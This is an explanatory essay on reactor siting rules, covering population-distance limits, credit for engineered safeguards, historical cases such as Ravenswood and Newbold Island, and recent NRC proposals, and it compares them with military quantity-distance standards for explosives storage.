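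Another argument against the change is defense in depth. The old 20-mile circle did not depend on a calculation of how a reactor would behave. Under Option 3, the size of the circle comes from the same kind of analysis that supports the claim that the reactor is safe, so one mistake can weaken both protections. If the analysis underestimated the release by a factor of ten, and doses fell with distance as they did in the 1962 method, the circle's radius would be 4.6 times too small and its area about one twenty-first of what it should be. More people could then live close to the reactor, and each would receive ten times the expected dose.

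In 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted reactors of unproven design built in more isolated places. Option 3 lets an unproven design be built closer to people if the calculations support it. Whether this is reasonable depends mostly on how well tests and experiments can replace years of operation. Tests can show how a fuel behaves when it overheats, but they are less likely to reveal that a contractor installed a valve wrongly or that operators will misread an instrument. A smaller core can still release less radioactive material whatever goes wrong, so that argument for shorter distances doesn't depend on trusting the designers.

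When the Senate was considering another term for Baran in 2023, opponents put the vote first in a list of objections. They argued that limits written for large reactors might keep a new reactor off the site of an old coal plant, regardless of how dangerous the new reactor was. *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, makes a legal version of the argument. It says that laws Congress passed in 2019 and 2024 require the NRC to modernize how it treats population density.

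### A radius that depends on the calculated dose

NRC staff published their wording in the *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) and finalized it in February 2024 as an appendix to Regulatory Guide 4.7. The guide's main text, which covers population density out to 20 miles, still applies to large water-cooled reactors. Developers of advanced reactors, including small water-cooled ones, can use the appendix instead.

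The table shows how the radius and the number of people allowed within it depend on the distance from the reactor at which the calculated dose falls to 1 rem over 30 days.

| Distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem (miles) | Radius of the density test (miles) | People allowed within that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 6,300 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 39,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 157,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 628,000 |

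The new radius is smaller than 20 miles only for reactors with small releases. In the 1962 method, the dose falls from 25 rem at the edge of the low population zone to 1 rem at about 8.5 times that distance. The new radius is twice the 1-rem distance, so it would be about 17 times the radius of the low population zone if an advanced design followed the same pattern. A low population zone of 1.2 miles would then still require a density test out to 20 miles. This is only a rough guide, because the two calculations use different accidents and exposure times.

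The density test does not apply if the dose at the site boundary stays below 1 rem. The only remaining population limit is then the rule on centers of more than about 25,000 people, so the reactor could be built inside a town of up to that size. A small change in the estimated dose can therefore greatly change how many people may live nearby. Suppose the site boundary is a quarter of a mile from the reactor. If the dose there is just above 1 rem, the density test covers a radius of about half a mile, within which no more than about 390 people should live. If a revised calculation puts the dose just below 1 rem, the site can be in the middle of a town of 20,000.

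Much therefore depends on which accidents the applicant has to include. Developers who use the endorsed method for reactors without water cooling have to consider accidents too unlikely for the plant's main safety equipment to be designed around. Developers of water-cooled reactors start from the traditional core melt and add severe accidents that threaten the containment. Developers who use another coolant but still rely on a conventional containment have to assume a cautious estimate of the release that covers every credible accident.

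The NRC staff also tell this last group to assume that radioactive material escapes from the innermost barrier, usually the fuel, however good the fuel is. Experiments should support the assumed release, independent experts should review it, and no safety function should depend on a single feature. These conditions partly answer the objection about independence because they require several barriers within the plant, but they can't replace the 20-mile circle as a barrier outside it.

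### Comparing societal risks with societal benefits

In March 2026 the NRC went further and allowed some applicants to justify a site that fails the population center rule. The change is in Part 53 of its regulations, a new, optional licensing route for all types of commercial reactor. Part 53's siting section, *Population-related considerations*, still requires every site to have an exclusion area, a low population zone and a population center distance. As of May 2026, it also keeps the usual 25 rem dose limits.

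Under the change, a site must either meet the one-and-one-third rule for distance from the nearest city or be acceptable to the NRC on the basis of "assessments of societal risks in comparison to societal benefits for the specific site". The same comparison can justify a site near a very densely populated center. The NRC still generally prefers low-density sites, and it will consider safety, environmental and economic factors. The older regulations also let it consider such factors, but only for sites away from very densely populated centers.

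The section gives no formula for comparing risks with benefits and no ratio that the benefits must reach, so the choice of method matters a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a severe accident would cost society $200 billion more near a city than in remote countryside, and analysts put its chance at 1 in a million per year. The added risk then averages $200,000 a year. If the city site saves $10 million a year in power lines and other costs, the benefits are fifty times the risks. The two would be equal only if the accident were fifty times likelier than estimated, or about 1 in 20,000 per year.

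Supporters could reasonably find a fifty-fold margin reassuring. But when estimated frequencies are this low, comparing averages would seldom rule out a site. Customers across a whole region could also pay less for electricity while the residents of one neighborhood bore the risk. A comparison that gave extra weight to very large accidents, as many rules on societal risk do, could produce a different result.

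The assessment of societal risk under Part 53 only partly resembles Option 4 of 2020. Option 4 would have replaced a limit on population density with a fuller measure of harm, which also included displaced residents and lost land and which the staff could have compared with other dangers that society faces. The Union of Concerned Scientists preferred it to the other proposed changes. Under Part 53, the assessment is an alternative for applicants whose sites fail the usual test, and it counts the plant's benefits in their favor.

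### The proposal of July 2026

Most American reactor licenses have come through two older routes, whose applicants follow the siting rules in Part 100. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed extending the comparison of risks and benefits to these applicants, partly so that all applicants would face similar requirements. The proposal is part of a much larger revision that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The agency allowed 45 days for comments, and its chairman expected the Commission to review the rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The existing Part 100 applies until a final rule takes effect.

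The proposal would explicitly allow reactors inside densely populated centers with more than about 25,000 residents if the assessment justified them. The agency lists a larger total dose to the population and larger economic losses after an accident as examples of added risk. It lists the chance to use a retired fossil fuel plant's infrastructure as an example of a benefit. It has promised guidance on how to carry out these assessments but did not publish it with the proposal.

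Another part of the proposal could affect when applicants count the population. A company can obtain an early site permit before it is ready to build. Under Regulatory Guide 4.7, it has to assume that the NRC approves the plant at the end of the permit's term, so that the count reflects any growth until then. The proposal would abolish expiration dates for these permits, so the NRC staff would have no obvious date for the count.

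Under the proposal, a reactor would be in Tier 1 if its "unmitigated consequence" is a dose of less than 25 rem at the exclusion area boundary. This is roughly the dose calculated by ignoring safety equipment that would reduce the release. The agency chose this measure because an earthquake or flood could disable all of a plant's protections at once. Tier 2 would include reactors whose developers have not calculated the unmitigated dose.

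This test is stricter in one respect than the 1962 calculation, which assumed that the containment building would hold back nearly everything. A reactor that passes could do little harm at its boundary even if its protections failed together, so its developer could investigate the site's earthquakes, weather, geology and water in less detail, at lower cost. The tiers would not limit the number of neighbors, since the 25 rem is again the dose to one person at the boundary. Developers in both tiers could use the comparison of societal risks and benefits to build in a crowded place.

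## How reactor regulators weighed distance against engineering and cost

Limits on the number of people near a reactor push plants away from the customers who buy their electricity. American utilities resisted this from the start. *Book Reviews* (Jordan, 1983), a review of David Okrent's history of reactor regulation, recounts that they argued strongly for building reactors close to where people used the most power. Okrent, a nuclear engineer, had spent about twenty years on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent expert panel that reviewed reactor applications for the government.

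### What a remote site costs

A remote plant needs longer power lines, and the lines turn some of the electricity into heat. For an ordinary three-wire transmission line, the power lost is

**loss = P² × R × L ÷ V²**

where P is the power sent, R is the resistance of each wire per mile, L is the length in miles and V is the voltage. Suppose a plant sends 1,000 megawatts over a 345,000-volt line whose wires each have a resistance of 0.05 ohm per mile. The line loses about 0.42 megawatts per mile, or 12.6 megawatts over 30 miles, which is a little more than 1 per cent of the plant's output.

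That comes to about 110,000 megawatt-hours a year. At a hypothetical price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the utility loses $5.5 million a year. If the line costs $3 million per mile to build and the utility pays 8 per cent a year on the money, the line costs another $7.2 million a year. Thirty miles of distance would therefore cost about $13 million a year for as long as the plant runs. A second line, built so that one fault could not cut off the plant, would halve the losses but double the construction cost, raising the total to about $17 million a year.

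The utility also has to control the exclusion area. Under the 1962 method, with no allowance for sprays or filters, a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts needs an exclusion distance of about 1.4 miles. That is a circle of about 6 square miles, or nearly 4,000 acres, which a company might be able to buy in farmland but not in a city.

Nuclear power also had advantages over coal for a city. Time's *Atoms Downtown*, an article from the early 1960s, pointed out that nuclear plants give off no smoke or fly ash. A reactor's fuel also takes up very little room, while a coal plant needs a large stockpile on expensive urban land.

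### How safeguards shorten the distance

The 1962 rule gave utilities a way to avoid some of these costs, because an applicant could claim a shorter distance for sprays, filters or a tighter building. Regulators call this giving credit for engineered safeguards. In the 1962 method, the radius of the low population zone in miles is roughly

**10.3 × (P × F)^(2/3)**

where P is the reactor's thermal power in thousands of megawatts and F is the fraction of the staff's assumed release that still escapes. The table applies this to a reactor of 3,293 thermal megawatts, a size that a New Jersey utility planned to build in the early 1970s.

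| Fraction of the assumed release that escapes | Low population zone (miles) | Population center distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 23 | 30 |
| One tenth | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| One hundredth | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| One thousandth | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The formula covers only the thyroid dose. At the shortest distances, gamma rays coming straight through the walls could be the bigger problem, and only thicker shielding would reduce them. But the table shows that credit for the reductions DiNunno and colleagues thought possible could allow a site in a town instead of one in the country.

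Filters that remove nine-tenths of the iodine would cut everyone's dose to a tenth if the distances stayed the same. If the utility uses the credit for the filters to shrink the zone instead, a person at the new boundary can still receive 300 rem to the thyroid, or 3,000 rem if the filters fail. Without the credit, the boundary would have been 23 miles away, and the 300 rem calculated there would not have depended on any filter.

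The Atomic Energy Commission knew it could not yet say how much distance a given safeguard could replace. It called the rule an interim guide in its notice of April 1962, and it expected the plants then operating to provide a better basis for "weighing the effectiveness of engineered safeguards versus plant isolation as a public safeguard".

Regulators could answer only part of that question from operating experience. Years of running a plant show how often pumps and valves fail, but they reveal little about how a containment building behaves around a melted core, because cores almost never melt. The most important evidence could come only from experiments or from the accidents the rule was meant to guard against.

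### Indian Point and Ravenswood

Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric company, built its first reactor at Indian Point, on the Hudson River about 30 miles north of the city. Jordan writes that approval of a site so close to the city reflected confidence in the containment vessel. The reactor was fairly small, at 585 thermal megawatts. The 1962 method would have allowed a population center less than 10 miles away, so New York was well outside the limit.

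In December 1962 the company applied to build a much bigger plant at Ravenswood, on the East River in Queens. According to History News Network's *New York's Nuclear Future That Might Have Been*, the site was less than two miles from Times Square, and the plant's 1,000 megawatts would have exceeded the combined output of all other American nuclear plants.

Urban Omnibus' *A Question About Tomorrow* quotes Richard Hunt, who wrote about the plan at the time and called it a "simple business proposition". Consolidated Edison wanted to make power near its customers, and its lines already converged on Ravenswood. According to the encyclopedia article *Ravenswood Nuclear Power Plant*, the company also hoped to avoid the costs of running long lines from outside the city and stockpiling coal for its new power station on the same site.

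The encyclopedia article also reports that in 1963 about five million people were within 5 miles of the site during the day. NRC staff's current density test would allow about 39,000 in that area.

In 1963 the Long Island Press quoted an Atomic Energy Commission document which said that a reactor like the one Consolidated Edison planned should be 13.7 miles from the nearest densely populated place (Long Island Press, *Fight for a Green Nuclear Free Long Island Continues*, 2022). The staff's 1962 table gives the same distance for a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts, and it may have been too low for Ravenswood. The nuclear part of the plant was to supply 750 megawatts of electricity, with an oil-fired superheater adding the rest, and Jordan describes two reactors. At about three thermal megawatts for each electrical one, each reactor would have produced roughly 1,100 thermal megawatts. The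 method gives about 15 miles if an accident in one reactor could not spread to the other, and about 24 miles if it could.

Consolidated Edison responded by proposing a double containment that it argued would prevent any release. Under the formula, a reactor needed some distance unless its building leaked nothing. To fit the low population zone of one such reactor within a tenth of a mile, the building would have had to leak less than a thousandth of what the staff usually assumed, or under a millionth of its air per day. Nobody had run a large power reactor inside a building like that. Regulatory staff and the advisory committee debated whether zero leakage was achievable but reached no clear consensus, and some committee members had serious doubts.

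Opponents supported a bill in the City Council to ban nuclear plants within the city limits. The Council didn't pass it, but the company withdrew its application before regulators had to decide. Pace University dates the withdrawal to January 1964, after a public outcry, while *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* (Lochbaum 2014), a Union of Concerned Scientists article about the manuscript behind Okrent's book, dates it to late 1963. David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, welcomed the withdrawal as good for the health and safety of New York.

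The dispute was part of a larger one, since other utilities also asked to build near cities. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of nuclear regulation, devotes a chapter to it. While the application was pending, *Time* wrote that approving the plant would bring protests from the neighbors, but refusing it would slow the development of cheap nuclear power, which the agency also had a duty to promote.

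Lochbaum treats this as a question of fairness and asks why, if the reactors the agency approved were safe enough for rural areas, they were not safe enough for New York. The agency could have answered that no reactor is perfectly safe, and that the same small chance of an accident is a much bigger problem with five million neighbors than with five thousand. But that would have meant admitting to the five thousand that an accident could happen, which was awkward for an agency trying to persuade people to accept reactors.

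The company built a second reactor at Indian Point instead. Reactors were quickly getting larger, which made the distance to New York matter more. With no credit for safeguards, the 1962 method gives a minimum distance of 28 miles between a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts and a population center, nearly the distance from Indian Point to the city.

### What a melted core does to the containment

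The credit for containment depended on the assumption that a core melt and a containment failure were independent events, so a catastrophic release would require both to happen by coincidence. Reactor experts were still making this assumption in November 1965, according to meeting minutes that Okrent found.

By June 1966 a subcommittee of the advisory committee was discussing what would happen if a large amount of molten fuel got into the containment. A few hours after shutdown, a core that ran at 3,000 thermal megawatts still gives off about 30 megawatts of heat. If nothing removes that heat, the molten fuel can melt through the bottom of the containment and sink into the ground, a scenario that became known as the China syndrome. In a large water-cooled reactor, a meltdown could therefore breach the containment that was meant to hold it.

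The chance of a catastrophic release depends heavily on whether a core melt can itself break the containment. Suppose a core melts once in 10,000 years, and the containment independently fails in one accident out of a hundred. A catastrophic release then has a chance of 1 in a million per year. If a melted core almost always breaks the containment, the chance for the same reactor is about 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher.

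Between 1965 and 1966, the same change could have reversed a utility's decision about where to build. If a catastrophic release would cost $200 billion more near a city than at a remote site, and the chance of one is 1 in a million per year, the extra loss averages $200,000 a year. That is far less than the $13 million a year for thirty miles of power line to the remote site. At 1 in 10,000, the extra loss averages $20 million a year, and the remote site is cheaper.

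Distance alone could not have made up for the loss of the containment building. The 1962 sample calculation assumes that roughly 1 per cent of the iodine-131 in the building's air leaks out, which gives a 1,000-megawatt reactor a low population zone of 10 miles. If the building failed at once and released all the iodine-131, the zone would grow to about 200 miles. The formula is not reliable at that distance, but clearly no authority could have prepared to evacuate such an area.

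The advisory committee called for a major research program on ways to protect the containment from a melted core. The manufacturers thought it more practical to prevent the melt. They recommended making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would be "incredible", and this approach prevailed.

The manufacturers had a good argument, because preventing a melt protects the plant's workers and its neighbors as well as people in a city miles away. But the 1962 calculation had assumed a melted core because nobody could be sure of preventing one. Once experts concluded that the building might not survive a melt, the public's safety around existing sites came to depend on the pumps that were supposed to prevent it.

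The distance calculation stayed the same. The older criteria in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations still assumed that the core would melt while the containment leaked at its expected rate, although discussions in 1966 had cast doubt on that combination for large reactors.

The partial core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that a meltdown was credible, and Jordan says the accident raised questions about the reliability of the cooling systems. But the containment held, and people off site received very small doses. Okrent concluded that plants would probably need new design features to limit the consequences of a core melt, in addition to the equipment meant to prevent one.

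According to *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, which draws on internal records cited by the historian Thomas Wellock, the Atomic Energy Commission's top advisers questioned in the late 1960s whether reactors such as those at Indian Point could run safely so close to metropolitan areas. Indian Point nevertheless kept operating until its last reactor closed in 2021.

### Newbold Island

The American Nuclear Society's *The Atlantic Generating Station* records that in 1969 Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, gave General Electric the contract for two reactors on Newbold Island, in the Delaware River between Trenton and Philadelphia. The low population zone was to have a radius of only one mile. Under the 1962 method, a reactor of 3,293 thermal megawatts can have a zone that small only if its safeguards hold back about 99 per cent of the assumed release.

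The advisory committee reviewed the site before the company applied and again in 1971, and judged it acceptable. Three members, including Okrent, added reservations. A licensing board then ordered a new population study that had to account for a real estate company's plans for the area.

The result did not change the majority's opinion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said in its *Supplemental Report on Newbold Island Nuclear Generating Station* (1973) that the new figures were not different enough from the old ones to matter. The utility had studied evacuating people up to three miles away, with all the planned housing built, and found this feasible. The committee agreed that a suitable emergency plan was possible, but it wanted protective measures to extend several miles beyond the one-mile zone, evidently because it thought the danger could extend past the distance in the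 calculation.

One of the three members, Nunzio Palladino, also asked for each reactor to have its own emergency power system, because he thought a plant at this site needed a more conservative design.

Within months the utility moved the project downriver to a 700-acre site beside its Salem plant and renamed it Hope Creek. The American Nuclear Society says only that the utility canceled the Newbold Island plant "for siting reasons". The committee had not rejected Newbold Island, so its formal advice does not explain the move.

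The reactors were the same, which makes the two sites unusually easy to compare. The figures for the new site come from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Hope Creek Generating Station* (1974). The nearest home was 2¾ miles away, the nearest city with more than 25,000 residents (Wilmington, Delaware) was about 18 miles away, and Philadelphia was 40 miles away. The radius of the low population zone had increased from 1 mile to 5, yet only about 1,500 people lived in it, or about 19 per square mile.

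A utility can draw a wide zone where hardly anyone lives, because the authorities can still protect everyone in it, and the utility then needs less credit for its safeguards. The larger zone therefore does not mean that the equipment had become worse. By the 1962 method, a 5-mile zone for these reactors requires the equipment to hold back about 90 per cent of the assumed release, so the safeguards could perform ten times worse than at Newbold Island and still meet the limit.

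The committee noted that the reservations of all three members, including Palladino's request for separate power systems, applied only to Newbold Island and not to Hope Creek. In effect, its members asked for more equipment when a reactor was closer to people. But they did not state in their letters how many miles a second power system could make up for, and another group of experts could have struck a different balance.

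### The attempt to separate sites from designs

The NRC returned to the question after seventeen years of experience with the 1962 rule. The 1979 task force wanted site requirements to be independent of plant design, and it published its report, NUREG-0625, that August, five months after Three Mile Island. In its February 1980 letter, *NUREG-0625, "Report of the Siting Policy Task Force"* (1980), the advisory committee listed independence from plant design first among the report's aims.

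A utility with excellent filters would then have had to meet the same distance and population limits as one with ordinary filters. Utilities could no longer have used better engineering to justify a closer site, so every improvement in the equipment would have reduced the danger to people living nearby.

Under a fixed distance rule, a reactor a hundred times safer than its predecessors would have had to be built just as far from its customers. One commenter asked the NRC to keep letting design features compensate for a poor site, provided the features had been tested. That condition is reasonable for a pump but much harder to meet for a containment building, since a realistic test would require a molten core.

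In July 1979 Senators Alan Simpson and Gary Hart sponsored an amendment that would have written into law specific provisions on the population around nuclear plants. The NRC's staff concluded that the agency would have to change its regulations substantially to comply, and that the amendment conflicted with the task force's report in one major area.

The NRC then began writing new rules. Its preliminary notice, *Modification of the Policy and Regulatory Practice*, asked for comments on seven of the task force's nine recommendations and on some alternatives. The notice cited experience since 1962 as the reason for the change and said the agency intended to finish quickly. But the staff stopped all work in mid-1981, according to the NRC's *Siting Policy Reformulation*. The credit for safeguards remained, and in 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants weigh a site's societal risks against its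 benefits, which would give them another way to justify building closer to population centers.

### Why the two sides still disagree

The best argument for distance is that it still protects people when equipment fails, whatever the reason. A plant's safeguards share the same ground, the same crew and often the same power supply, so a single event can disable several of them. Okrent's manuscript, finished in the 1970s, listed floods caused by earthquakes among the dangers a plant must withstand. Lochbaum notes that the Fukushima disaster confirmed this danger in March 2011.

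Distance also protects people when a safety analysis is wrong. For example, treating a core melt and a containment failure as independent affected the estimated risk of every large reactor whose siting relied on its containment. Neighbors can check their distance from a reactor on a map, without the laboratory and operator cooperation needed to check a claimed leak rate.

The best argument for engineering over distance is that distance costs money every year, and most reactors would never have an accident that made it useful. At the hypothetical $13 million a year, thirty miles of power line would cost $520 million over 40 years. The same money could pay for extra pumps, generators and filters, which protect the people living nearest the plant, whom a longer power line does not help. Distance moves an accident to a place with fewer people without making it less likely, and those people may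 have had little say in the decision and may not use the electricity.

The comparison also depends on what a city gets instead of a reactor. At Ravenswood, the alternative was a coal-burning power station among the same five million people. Its smoke was certain to do harm every day, while a reactor accident was unlikely, so someone who trusted the containment could reasonably have thought the reactor safer. A skeptic could have replied that the company might build the reactor up the river, pay for a longer transmission line, and still close the coal plant.

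One argument for distance is that it has to be settled before a plant is built. If experts find a flaw after ten years of operation, the operator can often add a pump, a generator or a filter, but it cannot move the reactor. By the time of the 1966 discussions, utilities had already chosen sites by relying on containment buildings, so better equipment was the only remedy short of closing the plants.

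## Munitions plants: distances set by the quantity of explosive

Regulators base the required distance from a munitions building on the weight of explosive inside, a method they call quantity-distance. The operator can therefore make up for a short distance long after construction by keeping less explosive in the building. Reactor operators usually have no way to make up for a short distance once the plant is built.

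The American military's distances are in the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *DoD Explosives Safety Standards* (DESR 6055.09), which apply to all the armed services. Private munitions plants come under the military's safety rules through their ammunition and explosives contracts, which already required this in 2005, according to a Defense Department proposal in the Federal Register that year. The figures below are from the November 2025 edition and apply to mass-detonating explosives, meaning those that can all go off at once.

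### The cube-root formula

The required distance is

**D = K × W^(1/3)**

where D is in feet and W is the net explosive weight in pounds, which leaves out inert parts such as steel casings. K is a number that the board chooses according to how much harm it will accept at that distance. A larger K means a longer distance and less damage.

The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads in three dimensions. When the blast wave has traveled a distance D, its energy fills a dome of air whose volume is proportional to D³. The pressure depends on the energy per cubic foot of air, and therefore on W ÷ D³. Eight times as much explosive produces the same pressure twice as far away, since 2³ is 8. Each value of K therefore corresponds to roughly the same peak pressure, whatever the size of the explosion.

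| K | Peak pressure (psi) | What may stand at this distance | Expected damage to an ordinary building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | The next step of the same production line, behind an earth barrier | Close to total destruction |
| 18 | 3.5 | Parallel production lines; lunchrooms and offices that only the plant uses | Half the replacement cost or more |
| 24 | 2.3 | Most public roads, up to 100,000 pounds | About 20 per cent of replacement cost |
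| 30 | 1.7 | Most public roads, above 250,000 pounds | About 10 per cent |
| 40 | 1.2 | Houses, up to 100,000 pounds | About 5 per cent |
| 50 | 0.9 | Houses, above 250,000 pounds | About 5 per cent |

For 100,000 pounds of explosive, the cube root is 46.4, and multiplying by 40 gives 1,857 feet, or about a third of a mile. Most public roads must be at least 60 per cent of that distance away, or 1,114 feet. A parallel production line must be at least 835 feet away, and the next step of the same line at least 418 feet if an earth barrier separates them.

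For 1,000,000 pounds, the cube root is 100 and K is 50, so houses must be at least 5,000 feet away and most roads at least 3,000 feet. The board allows more than 500,000 pounds only for energetic liquids, such as rocket propellants. At 500,000 pounds, the limit for everything else, houses must be at least 3,969 feet away.

K is probably larger for large quantities because a bigger explosion pushes on a wall for longer, so the same pressure does more damage. Between 100,000 and 250,000 pounds the board raises K gradually from 40 to 50, and the distance to houses grows by 70 per cent, about twice the increase that the cube root alone would require.

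At a fixed K, the distance grows more slowly than the quantity of explosive. The formula gives 928 feet for 12,500 pounds and twice that for 100,000. One store of 100,000 pounds therefore needs four times as much land as a store of 12,500, while splitting the 100,000 pounds among eight separate stores would take eight times as much. Land costs favor the single large store, although an accident there would be much worse.

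### What a house at the permitted distance would suffer

A house at the full distance can still suffer damage. Builders usually allow for winds of up to about 90 miles per hour, which exert 0.14 psi. The blast at K50 exerts more than six times that pressure. According to the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board, it would break about 60 per cent of small panes facing the explosion and practically all larger ones. At K150, which is 1.3 miles from 100,000 pounds of explosive, about half of the largest panes in the board's table would break.

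The board expects people inside a house at K40 to K50 to have a high degree of protection from death and serious injury, although glass and debris may still hurt some of them. It estimates the damage at about 5 per cent of the building's replacement cost. That is milder than NOAA's table, in which a house is already uninhabitable at 1.0 psi. Some of the disagreement may come from the duration of the blast, which a table of pressures leaves out, but the 5 per cent figure is still uncertain.

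The board lets workers face much higher blast pressures than the public, because a production line can't work if its parts are half a mile apart. Distance can't protect the people handling the explosive. On October 10, 2025, explosions in one building of a commercial explosives plant in McEwen, Tennessee, killed 16 employees, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), which was still investigating in March 2026.

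### Fragments and small quantities

A small explosion can throw fragments much farther than its blast can do serious harm. The blast formula gives only 317 feet for 500 pounds of explosive, but the board requires at least 1,250 feet between houses and any quantity from 451 to 30,000 pounds, unless an analysis of the structure supports a shorter distance. Bare explosive in the open has no casing or walls to throw, so the board uses K40 for it at any weight in that range. The blast formula reaches 1,250 feet just above 30,000 pounds and sets the distance for larger quantities.

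Some fragments travel farther than 1,250 feet. The board counts a fragment as hazardous if it hits with at least 58 foot-pounds of energy, about as much as a one-pound weight dropped from 58 feet. The minimum distance is meant to be far enough that no more than one hazardous fragment lands per 600 square feet. At that density, a person who presents a target of 6 square feet would have about a 1 per cent chance of being hit.

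The board's distances do not account for how far rockets could fly if the accident ignited their motors, because the board considers distances that long impractical. Such rockets could therefore hurt people beyond the required distance.

The required distance is the same for one farmhouse as for a suburb, except in thinly populated places. If no more than 25 people are in any 45-degree wedge of the ring between 900 and 1,250 feet, the fragment minimum drops to 900 feet for up to 11,400 pounds of explosive, the weight at which K40 gives 900 feet. The whole ring could therefore hold up to 200 people.

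The board also counts people on roads. A road with at least 10,000 car or rail passengers a day must be as far from the explosives as a house, while one with fewer than 400 has no minimum distance for fragments.

The type of building makes little difference either. The board recommends, but does not require, that bases submit plans for schools, high-rises and restaurants just outside the required distance. By contrast, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Quantity Distances and Other Explosives Licensing Criteria for Above Ground Storage* (2019) has a separate distance for vulnerable buildings.

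### How much credit engineering earns

The explosives board gives much less credit for engineering than reactor regulators did, at least when protecting the public. An earth barrier halves the required distance between production buildings, from K18 to K9, because it stops low, fast fragments that could set off the next building. It does not shorten the required distance to houses or roads.

Storing explosive under at least two feet of earth can shorten the required distance somewhat. For 100,000 pounds in a large, strong, earth-covered magazine (a storage building for explosives), houses may be as close as 1,625 feet at the front and sides and 1,250 feet at the back, instead of 1,857 feet without the earth cover. By 250,000 pounds the reduction no longer applies, and the distance is about 3,150 feet in every direction.

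Engineering matters more for deciding how much explosive to count. If barriers keep an explosion from spreading, only the stack that needs the longest distance counts. A single store of 500,000 pounds needs a distance of 3,969 feet, but five well-separated stores of 100,000 pounds need 1,857 feet each. If an explosion could spread among them, the operator must add the weights. Two 100,000-pound stacks side by side would produce one combined blast wave if they went off within about a fifth of a second of each other.

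Unlike reactor regulators, the military could check such claims with full-size tests. Zehrt (2026), in *Development and Technical Bases of U.S. Department of Defense Intermagazine Distances*, describes a 1946 test in Idaho that set off 500,000 pounds of explosives in one earth-covered magazine. The magazine 185 feet to its side cracked, but its door still worked and its munitions were undamaged. In a 1971 test in California, however, one magazine's doors faced the explosion across a barrier. The blast threw them inward, and four munitions inside burned.

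These tests show whether an explosion in one store will set off the next, but provide little evidence about whether a person in the next building would survive. The board warns that an earth-covered magazine at the minimum distance from another may still collapse completely.

### The American Table of Distances and Lake Denmark

Explosives manufacturers set the first widely used American distances themselves. They studied accidents spanning almost fifty years, including some that involved about a million pounds of explosives, and completed the American Table of Distances in December 1910. New Jersey later wrote the table into its laws.

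The table survives in the civilian explosives rules that the federal agency ATF administers. In the version the industry approved in 1991, a store of 230,000 to 250,000 pounds must be at least 2,155 feet from houses. The military distance for 250,000 pounds is 3,151 feet, so a house near a civilian store may face a noticeably stronger blast from the same quantity of explosive.

The military adopted the table after a disaster at the Navy's ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey. On Saturday, July 10, 1926, lightning started a fire there, and over about half an hour explosions spread from one storage building to two others. Smaller fires and explosions went on for three days, and about 200 buildings were lost. Zehrt puts the death toll at 21, while MSIAC's *Lake Denmark, New Jersey, USA* (2023), a summary from NATO's munitions safety center, gives 19. The depot had few staff on duty,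 so a working day could have brought many more deaths.

According to MSIAC, dangerously overloaded magazines made the 1926 explosion at Lake Denmark worse. The journal article *The 1926 Lake Denmark Explosion* argues that the American Table of Distances had not adequately allowed for magazines filled beyond capacity. If a building holds more explosive than permitted, the distance set for the permitted weight is too short.

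Army and Navy officers then investigated whether other depots had similar problems and reported that such an accident could happen again, according to the U.S. Army's *The three Rs of explosives safety*. In May 1928 Congress made New Jersey's laws the standard for Army and Navy storage and created a permanent joint board, the predecessor of today's Explosives Safety Board. Congress told the board to pay special attention to munitions stores so close to towns and industry that they would "constitute a menace to life and property".

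The table covered only a limited range of situations, and the board soon needed more. During the Second World War it gained authority to hire its first permanent technical staff. In 1949 the Attorney General confirmed that the board could both set and change the standards, and that the services had to treat them as binding minimums.

### Site plans and accepted shortfalls

To build an explosives facility, a base must send the board a site plan and get its approval. The same applies to an ordinary building within the required distance of explosives, and to any change that increases the hazard, such as storing more explosive. The plan gives the weight of explosive, the limit on the number of workers, and the distance to every building, road, power line and boundary that the explosion could affect. The base must also keep an up-to-date map of the hazard distances and make its general development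 plans consistent with it.

The distance for houses normally applies at the edge of the base, whether or not anyone lives beyond it. If the hazard distance extends past the boundary, the service must certify that the land outside does not need the protection, for example because the public cannot enter it, and must monitor that land for changes.

The military can also allow a distance shorter than the rules require. An official must show a strategic or compelling operational need, accept the added risk and document what the base is doing to reduce it.

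| Type of permission | What it allows | Time limit or review |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A temporary shortfall | Usually up to 5 years; review at least every 2 years |
| Exemption | A long-term shortfall | Review at least every 5 years |
| Secretarial exemption or certification | New construction that breaks the standards | Review at least every 5 years |

The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force must sign the permission for new construction. A base can't avoid this by promising to evacuate people or temporarily remove some of the explosive. If a waiver runs out before the base has fixed the problem, the next higher authority normally has to renew it. Whoever grants a waiver must control the money or other resources needed to fix the problem.

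The file must record how many people are exposed, including those who do not work for the Defense Department, and what a correction would cost, so later commanders can see which risks earlier ones accepted. But the official who accepts the risk belongs to the organization that needs the explosives, whereas a reactor operator has to convince an outside agency. The standards also do not require the neighbors' consent.

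The rules also leave a gap for older facilities. A building that met earlier standards can usually stay in use for the rest of its life if its purpose and hazard do not change, redesign is impracticable, and military needs prevent the base from storing less. Bases that can't meet the distances may apply to use a risk-based method instead.

### Why the rule is easy to enforce

The rule is strong mainly because its input can be measured. An inspector can count the munitions in a building, look up the explosive weight of each type in the Defense Department's classification system, add up the weights and measure the distance to the nearest house. The rule assumes that everything able to explode together does so, which means nobody has to agree on how likely an explosion is or how much material would escape.

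Classification can still be disputed to some extent. Some munitions burn or explode one at a time instead of detonating together, and the board sets different distances for them. It treats most mixed cases cautiously. If a building holds both mass-detonating explosive and propellant that would normally only burn, the operator must count all of it as mass-detonating. The load of a truck parked nearby counts too, unless the truck is far enough away that an explosion in one could not set off the other.

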